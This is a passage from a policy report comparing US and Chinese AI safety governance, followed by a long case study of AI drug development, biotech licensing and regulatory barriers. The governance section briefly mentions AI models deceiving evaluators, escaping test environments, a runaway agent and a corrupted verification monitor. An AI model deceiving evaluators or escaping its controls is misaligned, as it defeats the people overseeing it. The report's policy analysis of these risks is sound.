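China's most detailed official description of these risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. A national standards committee published it on 14 September 2026, after earlier editions in 2024 and 2025, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). It covers models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or escape from test environments, and recommends that developers check safety during training. But the framework is guidance, the analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. It also lists foreign export controls that cut off supplies as a safety risk, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*. American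 and Chinese officials may therefore both want to talk about "AI safety" but disagree about whether chip controls belong on the agenda.

China's binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer AI services to the public. Some must pass a security assessment and register before launch, and regulators can inspect their training data and algorithms. Zhao points out that releasing only a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service. No rule gives independent evaluators continuing access to a laboratory while it trains a model.

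The United States has no federal law that requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian commentary. Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, companies promised to find and fix safety problems, but the accord sets no duty or deadline for telling regulators. In December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Three major bills in Congress would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by 4 December. Some states have binding laws. Singer and colleagues explain that California's law lets companies design their own safety practices and gives public bodies a role in checking their claims.

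| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Main national text on frontier risks | Framework 3.0, which is guidance | White House accord, which is voluntary |
| Checks before release | Binding for some public services | Mostly left to companies |
| Outside evaluators during training | No continuing access | Proposed, but not required |
| Reports of serious incidents | Binding duty to tell the authorities about serious cybersecurity incidents | No federal duty; some state laws |

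China has more binding rules than the United States, but on AI self-improvement, deception and escape, both governments still rely mainly on advice or voluntary promises. Both have limited means to check what companies tell them. Delo reports that the main American testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. In China, many of the best experts work at institutes that can't demand access to companies' models.

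The Chinese public also learns less about incidents. Alex Colville of ASPI explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that the 2025 reporting rules don't require public disclosure. None of the Chinese technical papers he discusses describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured test environment, but outsiders can't tell whether this has happened. Washington could therefore seldom compare a Chinese notice sent through the incident channel with a company's own public account, as Beijing could have done with an American notice after the Hugging Face break-in.

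Both governments have been more forceful when they feared what the other country might do with a model. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, attributes the American restrictions on leading models partly to worries about Chinese attacks on infrastructure. He says Beijing has similar fears about the United States and is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed. Delo reports that Chinese officials have visited laboratories to discuss limits on releasing such models. Both governments seem to take the dangers seriously, but these steps look more like defences against a rival than results of cooperation.

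### Whether talks have changed policy

No published account of these domestic rules traces them to a US-China talk. Framework 3.0 came out six days before the New York talks, but China had published a new edition in each of the two previous years, so the timing is weak evidence of a link.

The change most likely to have come from the talks is China's 2024 promise on nuclear weapons. China had declined to sign a broader text only two months earlier, so the talks may well have changed what its government was willing to say, but there is no sign that they changed what its military does.

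The incident channel would be clearer evidence, because both governments would have to assign staff and write procedures for it. It was not yet working in mid-November 2026, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). People briefed on the preparations told Reuters that the two sides had relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

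Public statements have changed more than policy. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi's call in July to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and other Chinese statements favouring coordination. MIRI campaigns for an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, so it has a reason to emphasise such signals. Official statements can lead to new rules, but they are much easier for a government to make than rules its own companies must obey.

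### Whether unverified talks only reassure

ChinaFile describes critics who say Beijing has long been deceptive in military talks and arms control, and will use AI talks as cover for complaints about export controls. ChinaFile accepts that the critics may be right. If so, unverified promises could be worse than none, because they might lead American officials to relax while China carried on as before.

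The usual defense of talks is that they make each side less likely to misread the other. Even Chris McGuire, who expects little from negotiations with Beijing, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that dialogue could build some confidence, VOA reported. This argument is convincing for accidents, but much less so for promises of restraint. If Beijing explains that a runaway AI agent came from a Chinese company, American engineers can compare the explanation with their own records, and Washington doesn't have to give up anything in return. But a country that slowed its AI research because of a false promise could lose its lead before discovering the deception.

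So far, neither government seems to be relaxing. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Afterwards, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times. False reassurance would be much more dangerous if the two countries agreed to limit training, and poor verification could make it worse. Kimpson's corrupted monitor would have shown an inspector no violation while the operator trained a forbidden model.

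Verification also depends on definitions that only talks can produce, such as which military operations count as "major" and how large a training run has to be before the other side may object. Officials can start settling those definitions now, while engineers work on the sensors.

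## Developing medicines with AI as a test case

Medicine should be one of the easiest fields for American and Chinese AI researchers to work on together, because a drug that treats lung disease in Shanghai will usually treat it in Chicago too. Klingelhöfer, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Research on artificial intelligence, machine and deep learning in medicine*, counted 1,054 joint US-Chinese papers up to 2022, more than for any other pair of countries. Western drug companies also buy rights to Chinese medicines on a large scale. If the two governments restrict joint work even in medicine, military uses of AI can't be the only reason.

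### What AI and each country contribute

A drug usually works by attaching to a target, most often a protein involved in the disease. Developers choose a target, design a molecule that acts on it, and test the molecule in cells and animals before giving it to people. Phase 1 trials check safety in a small group. Phase 2 trials compare doses and test for early signs of benefit, and Phase 3 trials test whether the drug works in more patients over a longer time.

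AI can help with several of these steps. Software can rank possible targets by comparing healthy and diseased tissue and searching published studies. Generative models can then propose new molecules that fit the chosen target. Once trials begin, AI can search medical records for suitable patients or predict which of them are likely to respond to the drug.

The clearest gains so far come before clinical trials. Insilico Medicine, a drug company built around AI, says it takes 12 to 18 months to get from a target to a molecule ready for final safety studies. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) compares this with an average of 4.5 years for traditional methods, but a company press release a month earlier put the traditional time at 2.5 to 4 years. The saving is probably large on either figure. Trials are harder to shorten, since a drug that patients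 must take for a year needs a trial of at least a year. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, drugs discovered with AI had failed in Phase 2 about as often as other drugs, and by mid-2025 none had passed Phase 3.

The United States contributes leading AI models, a lot of money and the world's most valuable drug market. Buyers spent $173 billion on biotechnology companies in the first nine months of 2026, 91% of it on American companies, according to BioSpace's *China's licensing deals soar as US biotechs enjoy a bumper M&A year* (2026).

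China contributes patients, chemists and fast, fairly cheap trials. According to Mondaq's *China's Rise As A Global Biopharma Innovation Hub*, a trial for a common type of lung cancer costs about $165,000 per patient in China and $296,000 in the United States, and China ran more than 7,000 clinical trials in 2025, compared with about 6,200 in the United States. Chinese contractors such as WuXi AppTec also make and test molecules for many American companies.

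### How Insilico developed rentosertib

Rentosertib, Insilico's lead drug, is the best-documented example of AI in drug development. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills patients within two to four years of diagnosis. Existing drugs can slow the scarring but not reverse it.

Calling Insilico a Chinese company is partly a matter of choice. It is legally based in the Cayman Islands, lists its shares in Hong Kong and issues press releases from Cambridge, Massachusetts. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) lists company offices in Shanghai, Hong Kong, Abu Dhabi, Montreal and New York. Its co-authors include scientists at Fudan University, the University of Chicago, Temple University in Philadelphia and a German university.

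Insilico's target-finding software combined data from the lung tissue of patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) with maps of how genes and proteins interact and text from papers, grants and trial records. To check the method, the developers had trained models only on information from before a certain date, then tested whether the models predicted targets that drug companies took up later. For IPF, the software ranked a protein called TNIK first among the proteins of its type. Researchers had linked TNIK to several processes that cause scarring, but nobody had tried it as a target for this disease.

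The company then used 30 generative models at once to propose molecules that would block TNIK, with each model able to learn from the others' best designs. Chemists made the most promising molecules. The early versions blocked TNIK well, but they dissolved poorly and liver enzymes broke them down too fast, so the team redesigned them. The whole process took about 18 months. Laboratory work was still necessary because each round of design depended on what the chemists found.

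Contractors in China, Japan and India tested the drug in animals. Volunteers in Australia received the first tiny dose. Phase 1 trials followed in Hangzhou, China, and in New Zealand, where 78 healthy people took part. The trials found no serious safety problem.

#### The Phase 2a trial

The first trial in patients took place entirely in China. Xu Zuojun of Peking Union Medical College Hospital led it, and 71 people with IPF took part at 22 sites, according to the hospital's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025). The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting.

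The main purpose was to test safety. AJMC gives these results:

| Group | Patients | Had any adverse event | Had a serious adverse event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% | 3 |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 72.2% | 2 |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 83.3% | 4 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 83.3% | 7 |

An adverse event is any medical problem during the trial, whether or not the drug caused it. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a 2026 review, reports no treatment-related serious events at the highest dose. Still, there were seven serious events among 18 patients, compared with three among 17 on placebo, which is a good reason to watch safety closely in a larger trial. The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers* reports that seven patients stopped treatment because of liver damage, four of whom were also taking nintedanib, a standard IPF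 drug.

The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo. Any average improvement is encouraging in IPF because lung capacity normally declines.

But the groups were very small. The 95% confidence interval, which indicates how uncertain an average is, ran from 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the 60 mg group and from a fall of 116.1 to a rise of 75.6 for the placebo group. A rough calculation from these figures puts the drug's advantage at about 119 millilitres, with an interval from about −11 to 249, so chance could explain the difference, though a real benefit seems more likely than not. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, another 2026 review, presents the 98.4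 millilitres as a statistically significant gain over placebo, but that figure is the change from the patients' own starting point, so the review makes the result look firmer than it is.

#### The Phase 3 trial

The next trial should give a much better answer. It will compare rentosertib with a placebo for 52 weeks in 320 patients, as Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in July. Xu is leading this trial too. The first patient received a dose on 9 September 2026, and Xu expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

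This trial is also in China, although the Phase 2a researchers had called for longer trials in patients "from around the globe". Insilico started a separate Phase 2a trial in the United States in February 2024, with 60 patients planned, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. As of March 2026, FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT05975983* listed no results for the US trial, and they are not due until February 2027. The company has since put its application to test the oral drug in the United States on inactive status, citing a change of research strategy. Scientists in at least four countries helped create rentosertib, but Chinese patients may be the only ones who can get it for some years.

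### Whether licensing is codevelopment

Chinese and Western drug developers do most of their business through licences. The Chinese company discovers a drug, and a foreign company buys the right to develop and sell it in certain countries. Chinese companies signed 10 such deals in 2019, with a potential value of about $1 billion, and 157 in 2025, worth up to $136 billion. In the first half of 2026 they signed 81, worth up to $110 billion. China's share of the value of drug licensing worldwide has reached 58% in 2026, while the American share has fallen from 56% in 2024 to 26%.

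American and European companies are both major buyers. Britain's AstraZeneca and the American companies Pfizer and Bristol Myers Squibb have each committed more than $16 billion to Chinese partnerships since the start of 2025, according to *Drugs from China are reshaping biotech. Track the licensing deals here* (Fidler, 2025).

The headline figures are much larger than the amounts buyers pay. Of the $110 billion for early 2026, buyers paid only about $5 billion upfront, as City News Service's *China's Biotech Licensing Boom Has a Value Problem* (2026) reports. The rest depends on the drugs passing trials and selling well, and most drugs fail.

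Under a plain licence, the two companies work one after the other, so it isn't codevelopment. In January 2026, for instance, AstraZeneca agreed to pay the Chinese company CSPC $1.2 billion upfront for access to eight obesity and diabetes programmes and some of its drug-design technology. CSPC will take the first drugs through Phase 1. AstraZeneca will then develop them outside China, and CSPC will keep the Chinese rights. The companies divide the work and the territory, but they need to share little know-how after the handover.

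An earlier deal between the same companies depends more directly on AI. In June 2025 AstraZeneca paid CSPC $110 million to use its AI system to search for oral drugs, mainly for chronic diseases. CSPC could receive up to about $5.3 billion in total. Its scientists do the research in Shijiazhuang, in northern China, and AstraZeneca can buy the rights to the results. This deal is closer to collaboration because AstraZeneca helps choose the targets, but the AI system stays with CSPC.

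Some deals do include full codevelopment. In May 2026 Pfizer and the Chinese company Innovent agreed to work on 12 early cancer drugs, for $650 million upfront and up to $9.85 billion later. Only four of the 12 programmes are codevelopment in the full sense, in which the companies will share development costs, sell the drugs jointly in the United States and Europe, and split the profits. The other eight are licences of one kind or another.

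Insilico makes a similar distinction in its accounts, separating drugs it develops alone, drugs it codevelops while keeping some of the intellectual property, and research for others in which it keeps none. Its contracts of all kinds since 2021 are worth up to about $11 billion.

Insilico has also trained a small AI model with Liquid AI, an American company. The model has 2.6 billion weights and can plan how to make a given molecule. This is only a partial example of US-Chinese codevelopment because Insilico works in several countries, but it shows that companies can build a specialised scientific model across borders. Sharing posed little risk to either company, because a model of this size is far from the frontier and neither sells a general chatbot that competes with ChatGPT.

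### Two public health precedents

Commercial deals divide the profits from a drug, whereas public health research can benefit people who never pay for it. In the 1990s, American and Chinese scientists ran one of the most successful projects of this kind. They tested whether folic acid, a B vitamin, could prevent neural tube defects, severe malformations of the brain and spine that begin in the first weeks of pregnancy.

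The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Beijing Medical University worked with health services in northern and southern China from 1993 to 1995. Health workers offered women a daily pill with 400 micrograms of folic acid. The researchers compared the pregnancies of about 130,000 women who took the pills with those of about 118,000 who did not. In the north, where neural tube defects were common, the rate was 4.8 per 1,000 pregnancies without folic acid and 1.0 among women who started taking it before conception. In the south, the rate fell from 1.0 to 0.6.

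The women chose whether to take the pills, so other differences between them may explain some of the effect. But those differences can't easily explain a fall of almost four-fifths in the north, and a British randomised trial had already found that a larger dose protected women who had had an affected pregnancy. The Chinese results showed that a small daily dose also protected women with no such history. CSIS credits the work with helping to prevent millions of birth defects, which seems possible given how many countries now recommend folic acid or add it to flour. The United States, though, had ordered its addition to flour before the results came out.

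The collaboration worked because each side supplied something the other needed. China had far more affected pregnancies, which made a clear answer possible within a few years. The Americans brought money and experience in tracking birth defects. Nobody could use the answer as a weapon, and the two sides had little commercial reason to fight over a vitamin pill.

The oral polio vaccine came from a similar exchange between Cold War enemies. Albert Sabin, an American virologist, had developed weakened live viruses that could protect people against polio. He struggled to test them at home because millions of American children had already received Jonas Salk's injected vaccine. In 1956 Sabin met Soviet scientists, including Mikhail Chumakov, and later sent them his virus strains. By the end of 1960, Chumakov and his colleagues had made the vaccine and given it to more than 70 million people in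 the Soviet Union.

Because some American scientists doubted the Soviet results, the World Health Organization sent Dorothy Horstmann, a polio expert at Yale, to examine the trials independently in 1959. She reported that the researchers had run them carefully. After her review, the United States began to license Sabin's vaccine in 1961, and American children benefited from the tests on Soviet children.

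### The barriers in 2026

Drug developers today face rules that neither of those projects faced. Most of these rules concern who owns a company, where patients' data goes or which contractors do the work, and few mention AI.

#### The BIOSECURE Act

Congress passed the BIOSECURE Act in December 2025. It bars federal agencies from buying from "biotechnology companies of concern" or contracting with firms that use those companies' equipment or services for government work. The White House budget office must publish its first list of these companies by 18 December 2026. The law does not stop a private company from hiring a listed Chinese laboratory for non-government work, but many drug companies also sell to the government and will not want to keep two supply chains.

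WuXi AppTec's experience shows that a listing can do a lot of damage even if a court later blocks it. In June 2026 the Pentagon put the company on a list of Chinese military companies, which is separate from the BIOSECURE list but is one route onto it. A federal judge blocked the decision in August, but by then customers had already cancelled contracts and moved projects to competitors. The government had cited a 5.32% stake held by a Chinese state aviation fund. According to National Law Review's *BIOSECURE Act Update*, that figure was the share of the fund's own money invested in WuXi, and the fund owned only about 0.001% of the company. The budget office can still put WuXi on the BIOSECURE list by another route.

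This matters for AI because a model's designs are of little use until a chemist makes them. HD Biosciences, one of the contractors that tested rentosertib in mice, has belonged to WuXi since 2017. An American developer repeating Insilico's method would now have to consider whether such a supplier might be added to the list during the project.

#### Limits on investment

On 22 October 2026 the US Treasury proposed a ban on American investment in much of Chinese biotechnology. Representative John Moolenaar welcomed the proposal in the Select Committee on the CCP's *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains* (2026). The public can comment until 7 December, and the final rules are due by March 2027.

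The ban would leave licences legal but affect deals in which the partners share ownership, including the popular "NewCo" model (Barrie, 2026, *US targets Chinese biotech investment, but licensing deals remain exempt*). In a NewCo, investors set up a new company to develop a Chinese drug abroad, and the Chinese inventor usually keeps a stake. A week before the Treasury's announcement, China tightened its own rules on transferring ownership of some biotechnology, such as gene therapies, and also exempted licences (BioSpace, *US explores China biotech restrictions, exempts licensing deals*).

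Both governments have therefore left alone deals in which one company hands a drug to another, but restricted some that would tie the companies together for longer. Cost-sharing contracts like Pfizer's with Innovent seem safe for now because neither company has to buy shares in the other. That could change if Congress passes the pending Biotech Investment National Security Act, which would extend government screening to licences.

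Existing investment rules ban American investment in Chinese developers of AI systems trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, using more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, according to Legal 500's *Outbound And Down* (2026). Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so training a model with 7 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens would take about a twelfth of that limit. Most university projects would be well below it. People could misuse drug-design models to create harmful substances, so some limit on the most powerful ones is reasonable.

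#### Health and genetic data

Developing medicines with AI requires patient data, which both governments treat as a security matter. A US Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 bans commercial deals that would give Chinese organisations access to genomic data on more than 100 Americans. For ordinary health records the threshold is 10,000 people, and some arrangements above it are legal if the American side meets strict security requirements. The rule applies even if patients' names are removed. It exempts federally funded research and most data from trials that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. It may also not cover unpaid exchanges between universities, but the National Institutes of Health has separately closed its restricted databases to researchers in China.

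China's rules on human genetic resources are stricter in some ways. Foreign organisations may not collect or store Chinese people's genetic samples themselves and must work with a Chinese partner, which is entitled to a share of any patents. Joint research generally needs government approval, but trials meant to get a drug approved in China need only a notification if no samples leave the country. Sending the genomes of more than 500 people abroad can trigger a security review. These rules do not cover scans or ordinary medical records, but China's general data laws do.

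#### Doubts about trials run only in China

The FDA accepts foreign trials, but it wants evidence that the results apply to American patients and medical practice. In February 2022, its outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that sintilimab, a cancer drug from Innovent and Eli Lilly, needed another trial. The companies had relied on a trial run only in China, which compared the drug with a treatment that was no longer standard in the United States. The FDA refused approval the following month.

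A successful Phase 3 trial of rentosertib would raise the same problem. The FDA could ask for a further study in Americans, whose diets, other illnesses and access to existing IPF drugs may differ. This concern is scientifically sound, but American policy also favours domestic trials for economic reasons. In June 2026 the US health department announced Operation TrialBlazer, a plan to keep early trials in the United States by making them faster to start. A House committee report went further, proposing limits on the FDA's use of some data from Chinese sites, though Congress has not enacted them, according to National Law Review's *2 Tracks, 1 Enterprise Strategy*.

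#### Disputes over who benefits

American officials also consider some earlier joint projects one-sided. According to the Congressional Research Service, in 2017 they identified more than 400 Chinese patents connected to projects under the two governments' science agreement, which Chinese organisations had turned into products without any commercial benefit to the United States. The figure covers all fields and doesn't show that anyone broke an agreement. The Chinese partners may have patented more of the results or tried harder to sell them.

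Access to research materials has also caused disputes. China has reportedly withheld flu strains that American vaccine makers needed, and in 2019 it cut off access to US-funded coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Yet CSIS calls the two countries' joint flu monitoring critical to better seasonal vaccines. Such a partnership can work in most years and still fail when one government decides a sample is sensitive.

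### What a joint project could do now

Suppose an American and a Chinese hospital want to find a new drug for lung scarring with AI. They have no NIH grant for work in China, and neither is on a blacklist. The main parts of the project would face these limits in December 2026:

| Part of the project | Could it go ahead? |
|---|---|
| Choose a target with published methods and public data | Yes |
| Put patients' genomes from both countries in one database | Very difficult under both countries' rules |
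| Train a model on scans that stay in each hospital | Probably, with legal advice |
| Pay a Chinese contractor to make the molecules | Yes, but risky if the contractor may join the BIOSECURE list |
| Test the drug in patients in both countries | Yes, with both regulators' permission |
| License the drug to an American company | Yes |
| Start a jointly owned company in China with American money | Probably not, if the Treasury adopts its proposal |

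Clinical trials are less of an obstacle than the politics might suggest. Insilico is already testing ISM6331, a drug for mesothelioma and other cancers, in patients in China and the United States. The FDA granted the drug a faster form of review in July 2026. Running a trial in both countries also avoids the problem that blocked sintilimab's US approval, since regulators can see how each country's patients respond.

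Patient data is harder to share, but the hospitals could use federated learning. Each would train a copy of the same model on its own scans and send only the changes in the model's weights to a coordinator, so neither hospital would see the other's scans. The coordinator would average the changes and return the improved model for another round. If the American hospital had 6,000 patients and the Chinese one 4,000, the American changes would count for 60% of the average.

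This doesn't remove every risk. Someone who studies the changes can sometimes work out details of the patients whose data produced them, so the hospitals might have to add random noise, which makes the model less accurate. Lawyers would also have to consider whether sharing a model that could reproduce patients' records counts as transferring those records. These problems seem manageable for scans, but a cautious hospital would probably share only summary results for genomes, which can identify a person and their relatives.

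The hospitals could develop a drug together without pooling their data or jointly owning a company. They would lose some accuracy and pay more in legal fees. They could also share the finished AI model, because a small research model for reading lung scans would be of little use for building a frontier system.

### Trust and dependence

Some supporters of scientific cooperation hope that joint work on health will make it easier to discuss other subjects, including AI safety. The precedents only weakly support this hope. Soviet and American scientists were still working together on the polio vaccine when the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane in 1960, and the Cuban missile crisis followed two years later. The vaccine saved many lives but did little to improve relations between the governments.

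Recent trade in medicines hasn't built much political trust. The value of Chinese licensing deals rose more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2025. Over the same period, Washington restricted AI chips and many scientists gave up joint research. Relations might have been worse without the trade, but there is no evidence that drug deals have made either government more willing to share AI research.

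Medicine may be more useful to AI safety as a model of how to check a partner's work. Researchers normally register a trial's design before it starts, hide who is receiving the drug, and keep records that foreign regulators can inspect. These practices let American regulators use Chinese results without trusting the Chinese government, much as Horstmann's visit helped Americans accept Soviet results. The two countries could adopt some of these practices for AI tests, for example by agreeing in advance on what counts as a dangerous result.

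Critics worry more about dependence. If China supplied essential drugs, it could threaten to cut them off during a crisis. Moolenaar wants the medicines Americans rely on to be "researched, developed, and made in America". *Record Chinese biotech out-licensing meets rising US scrutiny* (Li, 2026) reports that the debate in Washington increasingly resembles earlier fears about rare earths.

That fear is most convincing for manufacturing. A Chinese factory can stop shipments overnight, and Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026) warns that American companies can't quickly replace their Chinese contractors. The fear is less convincing for licences, because once Pfizer has a molecule, its trial data and the right to make it, Beijing would struggle to take them back. A licence can even reduce dependence if the buyer makes the drug outside China.

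Another, slower danger is that American companies will buy so many early drugs from China that they stop discovering their own. The fall in the American share of licensing is consistent with this but partly misleading. Geoff Meyerson, who runs the investment bank Locust Walk, told BioSpace that American biotechnology firms usually sell the whole company when a buyer wants their main drug, while Chinese firms license the drug to raise money. John Crowley, who leads the industry's American trade group and often warns about China, still thinks the United States "cannot restrict our way to success".

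The Treasury acknowledges that its investment ban could harm public health or American companies, and has asked for comments on those risks. Qualifying second suppliers for essential drugs would be a better answer to dependence on Chinese factories, and would protect patients whether or not American and Chinese scientists kept working together.
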